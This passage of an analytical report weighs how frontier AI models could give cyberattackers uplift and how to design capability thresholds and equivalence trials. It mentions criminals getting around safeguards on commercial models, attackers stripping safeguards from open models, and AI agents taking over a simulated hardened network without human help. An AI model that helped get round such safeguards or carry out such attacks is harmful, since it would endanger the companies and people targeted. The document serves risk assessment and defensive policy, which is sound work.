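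Most of the figures for GPT-6 Cyber come from OpenAI, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification is limited. The 81 Firefox flaws have better support, because Mozilla classed them as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that Mozilla had already hardened the browser with several generations of frontier models. So the model helped even a team that had good tools and knew the code well.

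OpenAI's restrictions also show why this threshold calls for different safeguards. Limiting a model to vetted professionals keeps it from novices, but proof of skill doesn't rule out a skilled attacker, and some skilled attackers could steal a customer's account. OpenAI has added protections against stolen credentials, watches for activity beyond what a customer is authorised to do, and by default accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks.

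### Which attackers the NCSC expected to gain

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits. Skilled groups able to adapt a model or build their own would very probably get better at finding and using zero-days. Novices would improve "from a low base", mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

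This supports the view that skilled attackers will do the most dangerous things with AI, but it is less clear that they will gain the most from it. A beginner who goes from hopeless to mediocre may improve more than an elite team that gets slightly better, and the NCSC doesn't compare their gains.

The agency also expected much of the novices' improvement to come through skilled criminals, who would get around the safeguards on commercial models and sell the resulting tools as a service. A trial that gives novices only the developer's own product would not measure this. If professionals need six months to turn a new model into a tool that beginners can rent, testing how much the model helps professionals would give earlier warning of the danger from both groups.

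Recent tests cast doubt on the NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would remain involved. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of the research section in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

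The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but nobody responding to alerts, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't show that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

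AISI noted that a person steering the agent might improve the results, but it didn't measure how much. If the person adds little, the case for a separate threshold on skilled help weakens, because a novice could start the same run for the same $168. But if an expert could get the agent past a team of alert defenders and a novice couldn't, a test of novices would understate the danger.

### Few attackers, acting on orders

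Elite attackers are few, and they may already be so capable that AI adds little. But the Firefox results suggest that it could still help them, since even a heavily scrutinised program still had dozens of serious flaws for a better model to find. AI could also change how elite teams behave by making zero-days cheaper and faster to find. A team that has spent six months finding a zero-day will save it for an important target, because every use risks exposing it. If a replacement costs a few thousand dollars and takes a few days, the team can use the zero-day on lesser targets as well.

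The small number of skilled attackers is less reassuring when their tools can spread to many others, including people they never meant to help. WannaCry and NotPetya, for example, both used EternalBlue, an exploit that researchers widely attribute to the US National Security Agency and that leaked in 2017.

The objection that state hackers are limited by their orders is harder to answer. A government may already be able to disable a rival's power grid but hold back because it fears retaliation, and a better exploit wouldn't remove that fear. But orders depend partly on ability, since governments more readily approve operations that are cheap, likely to work and hard to trace. Outsiders rarely learn which operations a government considered and rejected, so there is little evidence on how often it rejected them for lack of ability.

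The objection is strongest for sabotage. Spies usually have standing orders to collect more information than they have time to collect, and professional criminal gangs don't wait for a government's permission. A threshold that covers skilled criminals as well as states would therefore be useful even if states' decisions never changed.

### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use the same models, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to approved security teams first. The Linux scan and its manual review took ten days, and by the end maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and prepared fixes for another 43. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes a cautiously hopeful comment from Linux creator Linus Torvalds that fixes were coming in faster than new reports. But the article also reports that Google's threat researchers found that monthly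 disclosures of flaws had more than doubled since the start of 2026, and that the number of flaws attackers exploited was following a similar trend.

A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, which helps them against anyone who hasn't installed it. OpenAI expects that less capable models may also be able to write exploits once a flaw is public. The NCSC observed in 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days. It saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, and predicted a divide between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't. Skilled attackers can choose their targets from the systems that fall behind.

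Restricting access can also hold back defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's separate tier for defenders, leave them worse equipped than attackers who strip the safeguards from open models. Applying this threshold by withholding a model from everyone could make that problem worse. Giving it to defenders first makes more sense, but the head start helps only if they can fix their systems before attackers get something comparable, and a hospital may need months to replace equipment that no longer receives updates.

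## Which kind of uplift adds most expected harm

A developer choosing between the four thresholds would want to know which kind of help to attackers does the most damage. One way to compare them is by expected harm, which is the average harm per year once each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. For cyberattacks, it comes from multiplying four numbers for each group of attackers and adding up the groups:

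yearly harm = sum over groups of *N* × *a* × *p* × *D*

*N* is the number of attackers in the group, *a* is the number of attacks each attempts in a year, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the average damage from a successful attack. Each candidate threshold depends on only part of this formula.

| Threshold | Depends on | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-equivalence | *p* for novices | The number of novices, how often they attack, and all gains by skilled attackers |
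| Attack volume | *N* × *a* | *p* and *D* |
| Cost per attack | The cost of an attempt, which affects *N* and *a* | *p* and *D* |
| Help to skilled attackers | *p*, *a* or *D* for professionals and elite attackers | All gains by novices |

Cost does not appear in the formula, but it affects how many attacks criminals find worth attempting. Of the developers' thresholds, only Google's current one, which refers to "additional expected harm", covers the whole formula.

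### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented.

| Group | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 2 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Professionals | 1,000 | 10 | 5% | $500,000 | $250 million |
| Elite attackers | 50 | 5 | 30% | $20 million | $1.5 billion |

Novices make two-thirds of the attempts but cause less than 0.1% of the harm, while elite attackers cause 86% of the harm with fewer than 1% of the attempts. A developer that counted attempts without separating these groups would mostly be counting failed attacks.

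AI could then change these numbers in four ways, one for each threshold:

| Change | Group's new yearly harm | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals attempt five times as many attacks | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |
| Elite attackers' chance of success rises from 30% to 45% | $2.25 billion | $750 million |
| Professionals' costs fall tenfold, and their attempts rise by the square root of ten (about 3.2 times) | $791 million | $541 million |
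| Novices match professionals' chance of success and damage | $500 million | $499 million |

Because the factors multiply, the added harm depends heavily on how much harm the group already does. A 50% increase in elite attackers' success rate adds $750 million in harm, while the harm from novices has to grow 500-fold to add two-thirds as much. Raising novices to professional level produces that growth, because their chance of success rises 50-fold and the damage per successful attack rises tenfold.

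A threshold based on attack volume would not detect the novices' improvement, because they make no more attempts than before, while testing whether AI raises novices to expert level would detect only that improvement and not the other three changes.

The estimate for cheaper attacks is especially sensitive to its assumptions. It assumes attempts rise in proportion to the number of profitable targets, which grew by a factor of the square root of ten under the least steep of the three target distributions considered earlier. Under the middle distribution, attempts would rise tenfold and add $2.25 billion, more than any change in the table. But lower costs mainly make smaller targets profitable. If each new victim lost $50,000 instead of $500,000, the same tenfold rise would add only $225 million.

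### How many novices it takes

A novice in the example causes $100 of harm a year on average. With a professional's chance of success and damage, the same person would cause $50,000, so each improved novice adds $49,900. With 10,000 novices, raising them to professional level adds the least harm of the four changes. Above about 20,000 novices it adds the most, and with 100,000 it adds five times as much as the extra attacks by professionals.

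The break-even number also depends on how much of a professional's performance the novices acquire:

| What novices match | Added harm per novice | Novices needed to add $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | $4,900 | 204,000 |
| Chance of success and damage | $49,900 | 20,000 |
| Chance of success, damage and number of attempts | $249,900 | 4,000 |

A trial that gives people attack tasks mostly measures their chance of success. Added harm also depends on whether novices outside the trial would attack as often as professionals and choose victims as large. Estimates of added harm based on the same trial result can therefore differ 50-fold.

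Twenty thousand people is only 0.02% of the 100 million adults in the hypothetical country, where 100,000 are willing to extort money from a company and 2,000 of those would act. If all 2,000 were new attackers at the level in the middle row, they would add $100 million a year. If all 100,000 acted, they would add $5 billion. The ranking therefore depends on how many people are held back only by a lack of skill, which a developer can't find out by testing its model.

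### Assumptions that change the order

The formula counts every successful attack as a separate loss, but attackers sometimes hit the same victim. Suppose that professionals and improved novices choose at random from the same 2,000 companies, and that a second break-in within a year does no further damage. The professionals' 500 successful attacks would hit about 440 different companies. Five times as many successful attacks would hit about 1,430 companies, only 3.2 times as many. Overlap matters less for elite attackers if they choose different targets and succeed only 75 times a year.

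*D* is also an average, so it can conceal rare disasters. The elite attackers' $20 million could mean that every success costs $20 million, or that one success in 500 costs $10 billion and the rest cost almost nothing. In the second case, there is a 14% chance of a disaster in any year, and most years look harmless.

Ordinary criminals can also cause a disaster by accident, for example if their malware spreads further than they intended. If one in 10,000 successful attacks causes such an accident, regardless of who the attacker is, and each accident costs $10 billion, then every successful attack adds another $1 million to expected harm. The table shows how overlap and accidents each affect the worked example.

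| Change | Added harm in the basic example | With overlapping victims | With rare accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attacks by professionals | $1 billion | $492 million | $3 billion |
| More successful elite attackers | $750 million | $750 million | $788 million |
| Cheaper attacks by professionals | $541 million | $325 million | $1.62 billion |
| Novices match professionals | $499 million | $305 million | $1.48 billion |

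Improving elite attackers adds the most harm when the example includes overlap, and the least when it includes accidents at a rate of one in 10,000 successes. If the rate were one in a million, the kinds of uplift would rank as they do in the basic example. Nobody has enough data to tell these two rates apart.

The added harm also depends on how defenders respond. If companies reacted to the wave of professional attacks by cutting the chance of success from 5% to 1%, five times as many attempts would add no harm. Companies are probably more likely to react to thousands of noisy break-ins than to a few espionage operations that they never notice. But a wave of attacks can also overwhelm incident responders, which raises *D*.

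### SaferAI's nine models

The most detailed published attempt to put real numbers into such a formula is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It uses the same four factors to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by an amateur (OC1 on RAND's scale) to espionage by a leading state (OC5). A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. The factors form a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each event can depend on others. Jackson and colleagues also recommend such networks for setting thresholds under uncertainty.

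One of the nine models covers ransomware gangs of about ten people that exploit a software flaw to get into firms with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly harm without AI:

- **Number of gangs:** They started with 700 groups that use ransomware supplied by others and assumed that 200 were ten-person gangs. They then multiplied by the shares that attack firms of this size (40%), both encrypt and steal data (40%), and get in by exploiting a flaw (29%). This leaves about 10 gangs.
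- **Attempts per gang:** The gang's workload suggested 150 attempts a year, past successes suggested 350, and the income needed to keep the members motivated suggested 400. The researchers settled on 200, giving most weight to the workload.
- **Chance of success:** They estimated the chance of getting through each of nine uncertain steps, such as running malicious code and moving to other machines, and multiplied them to get 6.4%.
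- **Damage per success:** They put recovery at $650,000 and the average ransom at $165,000, since about 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. The total is $815,000.

Multiplying these gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. As a rough check, the ransoms would bring in about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, which the researchers considered plausible.

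To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues asked security specialists how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to a model that could solve certain benchmark tasks. The tasks came from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, and BountyBench, which uses flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The specialists then discussed their reasoning in an online workshop and estimated again.

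Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a full set, one for each of five tasks across ten factors, and the process could take months. The human panel therefore covered only the ransomware model above. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five security experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, which both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's. This is a serious weakness in using the simulated estimates to compare thresholds, because a volume threshold differs from the others in the number of attackers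 and attempts.

### Which factors rose most

The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware model. The success rates with AI are the product of the most likely values for the nine steps. Murray and colleagues calculated the success rate without AI the same way, but they warn that combining several experts' most likely values like this is statistically unsound, so the figures are only a rough guide.

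| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

In this model the chance of success rises most, by a factor of about 2.2 in the last column. Across all nine models, Murray and colleagues found no factor that consistently accounted for most of the change, but the number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. Some human experts pointed out that AI could automate the most time-consuming technical work, while others doubted that gangs would want to take the extra risk.

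The worked example assumes that professionals would attempt five times as many attacks. These results count against that assumption, because even the AI in the last column raises attempts by only a quarter. The results don't rule it out, though, because the simulated experts gave especially low estimates for quantities. GPT-5.5 has also since solved nearly all of the Cybench challenges, so later models may have abilities that even a perfect benchmark score would not reveal.

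AI as of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine models. The increase was largest in the model of amateur phishing, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped with personal emails and research on victims. But the increases are multiples of the original harm, so amateurs could have the largest multiple and still add the fewest dollars of harm if they started from a low enough level. The phishing result therefore doesn't by itself support a threshold based on novices. In the other models, there was no clear relation between the attackers' skill and how much AI helped them.

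Expected harm fell in the models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest this happened because the simulated experts thought AI tools could get in the way, and because their ranges were often narrower than the original ones, which lowered the average. A state that found a tool unhelpful would presumably stop using it, so the fall is poor evidence that AI makes elite attackers less dangerous.

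The researchers also compared attacks on small and large victims to see whether AI would move attackers to more valuable targets. Ransomware gangs mostly increased their attacks on small firms. In the sabotage models, more attackers targeted large infrastructure, but successful attacks rose less there than against small facilities. AI may therefore raise *D* for some groups and hardly change it for others, and a test of expert-equivalence would not detect that difference.

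### How uncertain the estimates are

For the ransomware model with the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' range ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, with a 5% chance that the figure was lower and a 5% chance that it was higher. The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom, while the most likely value only roughly doubled, from $103 million with that AI to $196 million with one that solved every benchmark task.

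The comparison between two AI systems is probably more reliable than either total, because uncertainty about how much ransomware there was to begin with affects both. But the human experts' estimates had a longer tail of very high values, especially for more capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Their models also leave out new defences, and they describe an average, so they may understate rare disasters. The method is designed to estimate how AI changes an existing kind of attack, and the researchers admit that it struggles when nobody carries out that attack yet, such as script kiddies sabotaging the equipment that processes uranium. Without existing attackers and attempts, there is no baseline to multiply, so someone has to guess how many would appear. Anyone estimating the harm from newly capable novices faces the same problem.

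It might be better to ask experts to estimate total expected harm directly. A commenter on SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* expects this to work better than combining many small probabilities, especially when the experts know more about a model than its benchmark scores. A direct estimate can account for connections between the factors, but makes it harder to see why two experts disagree. Separate estimates for each factor would show, for example, that one expects 20,000 new attackers and the other expects 200.

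### Rare disasters from computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both methods to study one kind of rare disaster: worms that destroy data or make it unusable. A worm is malware that spreads between computers by itself. They estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that a worst-case version of either could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its code included an accidental kill switch.

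Their formula multiplies attackers' capability, their willingness and the potential damage. They think the main obstacle is building an "elite exploit", which works on widely used software, spreads without user action and gives the attacker extensive control. Attackers launched WannaCry and NotPetya within two months of the EternalBlue leak, which suggests that the other steps were much easier.

Halstead and Righetti asked security experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, build an elite exploit. In their risk model, this raised expected damage from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When they asked directly about worm damage, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly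 tripled. The median estimate of total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to launch a worm and what moderately skilled hackers could do. The survey also ended in January 2026, before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed a large improvement in writing exploits.

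This scenario concerns people who already have some skill and gain an ability that most professionals lack. A test of how much AI helps skilled attackers could measure that gain, but a test that compares novices with ordinary penetration testers would not. In the worked example, turning 34 of the 1,000 professionals into elite attackers would add about $1 billion a year in expected harm, as much as raising 20,000 novices to professional level. That assumes the 34 would choose the same targets as elite attackers, which is doubtful for criminals who want money.

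The danger in Halstead and Righetti's scenario still depends on how many people could carry out an attack, as the argument about novices does. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. If AI made releasing such worms easy again, some individuals would probably be willing to do it.

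### The harm that safeguards can prevent

The kind of uplift that adds the most harm may not be the best basis for a threshold, because a threshold is useful only if the safeguards it triggers prevent some of that harm. Respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey said refusals and similar safeguards would mainly affect less skilled attackers, since more sophisticated ones could probably get around them.

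Suppose safeguards prevented 80% of the added harm from novices in the worked example and 20% of the added harm from everyone else. They would prevent $399 million of harm from novices, $200 million from extra attacks by professionals and $150 million from elite attackers. A novice threshold would then prevent the most harm, even though novices add the least. With these inputs, this holds whenever safeguards are more than about twice as effective against novices as against the other groups.

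This is a good argument for a threshold based on novices, as long as novices can't switch to an open model of similar ability. The 20% might also be higher if the developer gave defenders access first.

### When small losses add up

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage as severe harm once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. If that means at least $200 billion, none of the changes in the worked example comes close. Adding that much damage would take about 4 million novices lifted to professional level, or 400,000 successful attacks each causing $500,000 in damage.

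It is unclear whether OpenAI would count such a total, because its definition sets no time limit and doesn't say whether the damage must come from one incident. OpenAI lists a greater volume of existing attacks as the risk beside its High cyber threshold, which suggests that separate losses count together. But one of its tests for choosing areas of risk requires severe harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Losses that build up over a year, while defenders have time to respond, may not meet that test.

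Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the definition counts yearly totals, ordinary crime may already meet it without any help from a new model, and the developer would have to decide how large an increase matters. A model that raised yearly losses from $300 billion to $330 billion would add three times the cost of NotPetya, even if no single attack cost more than $1 million.

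If only single incidents count, even Halstead and Righetti's $100 billion worm would fall short of OpenAI's monetary cut-off. It would easily meet the $1 billion cut-off in OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which does require a single incident. If only single incidents count, small attacks by novices would matter only because one might go badly wrong. In the example with one accident in 10,000 successes, 1,000 successful attacks a year by improved novices would give about a 10% annual chance of a $10 billion disaster.

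Deaths have to be estimated separately from financial losses, because an attack that costs a hospital $500,000 could also delay urgent treatment. A thousand such attacks might cause more deaths than one attack that costs a bank far more, but that comparison matters only if the threshold covers combined harm and not just harm from single incidents.

The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to compare uplift to many novices, which could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, with uplift that lets one actor carry out a very large attack. It also observes that developers' frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. A developer that sets a threshold by expected harm has to decide whether to add up the harm from separate incidents, and over what period. Otherwise, it could use the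 same estimates to justify either strict safeguards or none.

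## How equivalence to professionals would be tested

A developer can test for equivalence to professionals without knowing how many people would misuse its model. The most direct test would give three groups the same attack tasks and the same amount of time: novices with the model, novices without AI, and professionals without AI.

The developer can choose at random which novices get the model, so a large difference between the two groups of novices is probably due to the model. Comparisons with professionals are harder to interpret because people can't be randomly assigned to be professionals, who also differ from novices in age, pay and patience with artificial exercises. If the professionals got bored and performed below their ability, the model would look more dangerous than it is. Paying all participants a bonus for success would help prevent this.

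The usual trial compares only people of similar skill with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. RAND gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of them use AI. Some were novices and others had more technical experience, so the researchers could estimate how much AI helped people at each skill level. But the trial wasn't designed to test whether novices with AI performed as well as professionals.

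### Uplift without equivalence

Suppose that 10% of novices complete a task without AI, 30% complete it with AI, and 60% of professionals complete it. With 78 novices in each group, the gain of 20 percentage points would be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. But the novices with AI would still succeed only half as often as professionals, and a trial without professionals wouldn't reveal this.

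A non-significant result also doesn't show that AI gave no help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared 77 novices who could use AI models for laboratory work with 76 who had only the internet. Four people with AI and five without it completed the main series of tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. According to a calculation made afterwards, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

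Even if a trial includes professionals, a developer can't establish equivalence just by finding no significant difference between them and the novices. If that counted as equivalence, a very small trial would be the easiest way to find it, because small trials often miss real differences. With 20 people in each group, for example, success rates of 45% for novices and 60% for professionals would not differ significantly, but the confidence interval would run from novices doing 46 points worse to novices doing 16 points better.

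### Non-inferiority and the number of people needed

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one. They use a non-inferiority trial, which requires positive evidence that any shortfall is smaller than a margin chosen before the trial begins. For novices using AI, this non-inferiority margin would be the largest shortfall against professionals that still counts as "as good as".

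With a margin of 10 percentage points, the novices pass only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates (novices minus professionals) lies above −10. If novices succeed 58% of the time and professionals 60%, an interval from −9 to +5 passes. An interval from −12 to +8 fails because a 12-point shortfall remains plausible, even though the observed difference is the same. The test has no upper limit, since novices who outperform professionals are no less dangerous.

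If both groups truly succeed at the same rate *p* and the margin is *m*, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false pass to 2.5% when novices really fall short of professionals by the full margin. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing novices who are as good as professionals. The table uses a success rate of 60% for both groups.

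| Margin | People per group | Novice success rate at the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,505 | 55% |
| 10 points | 376 | 50% |
| 15 points | 167 | 45% |
| 20 points | 94 | 40% |
| 22 points | 78 | 38% |

The groups in the RAND and laboratory trials were about the size shown in the last row. A trial of that size could test only a very loose standard of equivalence, which novices might meet while succeeding less than two-thirds as often as professionals. Even 376 people per group would be too few if novices were slightly worse than professionals. If novices' true success rate were 55%, the trial would need about 1,530 people per group to have the same chance of showing that they were within the 10-point margin.

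Professionals would be hard to find in such numbers. Recruiting three novices for every professional would reduce the number of professionals needed from 376 to about 251. But the trial would need at least about 188 professionals however many novices took part, because with fewer, the professionals' success rate would be too uncertain.

Giving each person several tasks further reduces the number of participants needed. If everyone attempted six tasks, and each person's results had a correlation of 0.3 across tasks, about 157 people per group would be enough. The conclusion would then depend heavily on those six tasks, so the developer should draw them from a larger set and vary them between participants.

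A fixed margin also stops making sense when the tasks are very hard. If professionals complete only 6% of them, novices who complete none are within 10 points. Testing novices without AI guards against this by showing how large the gap is to begin with. If these novices complete 10% of the tasks and professionals complete 60%, the model must close four-fifths of the gap to meet a 10-point margin. If novices without AI already do nearly as well as professionals, the tasks can't distinguish between the two levels of skill.

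A more awkward problem with using this test for safety is that an inconclusive trial would leave the model below the threshold, and the developer could release it without the extra safeguards. In medicine, an inconclusive trial keeps a possibly inferior drug off the market. Suppose that professionals succeed 60% of the time and novices 40%, with 78 people in each group. The interval for novices runs from 35 points worse to 5 points worse, so with a 10-point margin the trial hasn't shown whether novices are as good as professionals.

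A cautious developer could instead treat the threshold as reached unless the whole interval lies below −10. It would then have to apply safeguards after an inconclusive trial, which would give it a reason to pay for a larger one.

### Choosing the professionals and the novices

The result also depends on which professionals take part. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a contest between ten professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. An agent system called ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and came second overall, beating every professional except the best one. The contest did not test novices using AI agents, but they could also beat the median professional and still fall short of the best.

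The median is the better choice for expert-equivalence, because the standard is an ordinary penetration tester, and a threshold based on the best testers would trigger much later. But estimating the median reliably would take more than ten people, since replacing two or three people in a group of ten could change it considerably.

Professionals also specialise. Someone who tests website security might succeed in 80% of attacks on websites but only 30% of attacks on industrial equipment. A novice with AI who succeeded 60% of the time on both would be worse than that tester at attacking websites and better at attacking industrial equipment. Criminals can often choose targets that suit their skills, so it is fairer to compare the novice with professionals working in their speciality. This requires recruiting a separate group of professionals for each kind of target.

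The trial also needs a clear definition of a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants in its study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack planning. For chemical attacks, participants must have completed at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject, but not a degree in it. A cyber trial could require people to be able to install software and exclude anyone who has taken a security course. Without such limits, a developer could make its model look safer by recruiting people who struggle with computers, or more dangerous by recruiting programmers.

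Keeping AI away from the other two groups takes effort. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to study. Professionals who have worked with AI every day for two years may also be out of practice without it, which would lower the standard that novices have to meet.

### Choosing the tasks and defining success

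Hacking puzzles are easy to run and score, but even the hardest ones test skills in isolation, as AISI points out in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Testing each stage of an attack separately has a similar weakness, because small gaps at each stage add up. AISI has therefore built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where an attacker must complete a long series of steps. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

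Such tasks make a large trial expensive. The university study puts the cost of a professional penetration tester at $60 an hour. At that rate, 376 professionals would cost about $180,000 for an eight-hour day of puzzles and $451,000 for a 20-hour attack, excluding novices' pay and the cost of building the network.

Most ranges also lack defenders. In the ranges that AISI used in April 2026, nobody responded to the attack and there was no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. This favours a novice whose agent tries everything at once over a professional who has learned to work quietly. Novices could therefore look equivalent to professionals on such a range but fail on a network with a security team. If the developer adds defenders, novices and professionals would have to face the same defenders or ones of similar skill.

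The developer must also decide whether an attack has to go undetected to count as a success. If it doesn't, a break-in that a security team would stop within minutes scores the same as one that nobody notices. Requiring attacks to go undetected could lower the novices' score a lot while barely changing the professionals' score.

Speed is just as important, because a generous time limit can hide a large gap between novices and professionals. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four computer-based biology tests that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on those tests, so the study doesn't show that novices with AI are as good as experts under the same conditions.

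Reliability matters less if the attacker can keep trying. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of its 10 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. That is enough for a criminal who needs one victim among many similar companies, but not for someone attacking a particular company that will change its passwords after the first failure. A trial should therefore report the success rate both on the first attempt and within a fixed number of attempts.

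### Training, tools and safeguards

Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, the models alone scored 60.5%, while novices using them scored 42.2%. Many novices checked the models' answers, and some may have rejected correct ones.

Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI, but some people in the AI group barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more were not clearly more successful, so extra use alone might not have helped. The researchers suggest that future studies could train people more thoroughly and more often.

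A trial of untrained people shows roughly what novices could do on the day of release. But a developer needs to know what they could do throughout the time the model is available, when they may have practised for months or copied somebody else's method. Participants should therefore get serious training in using AI, but not in hacking.

The tools that novices receive may matter even more than the training. Participants in RAND's trial used chatbots, and Sperisen and colleagues later found that newer models working as agents could solve the same challenges with little guidance. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. The operator needed no particular technical skill for this improvement, so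 a trial with a small budget could make novices look much weaker than they are.

Safeguards differed across the three human trials. Hong and colleagues used models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with them. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI encountered refusals.

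As in a test of cost, the developer should switch off the safeguards when deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. Otherwise refusals alone could keep the model below the threshold, and the developer would have no obligation to maintain the safeguards. A second trial with the safeguards on would show whether they work.

### Grading the tasks by human experience

Few developers will want to recruit hundreds of professionals for every new model. AISI uses a cheaper method. It sorts hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them, then tests which ones the model can do alone. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines four levels.

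| Level | Security experience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or none, but some technical knowledge | A data analyst or engineer |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years, or expertise in one specialism | Ransomware developers, analysts who monitor networks for attacks |
| Expert | At least 10 years | Veterans with deep knowledge of several areas |

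The boundaries are not entirely firm, because the report's summary describes apprentice level as less than one year of experience. "Professional" also spans more than one level, since a penetration tester with two years of experience would be an apprentice on this scale and one with five years would be a practitioner.

The method makes progress easy to track. The best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about 50% two years later. No model could complete any of the expert tasks before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them in April 2026. AISI can run each task five or ten times per model without recruiting anyone. It was still using four difficulty levels when it tested open-weight models in mid-2026.

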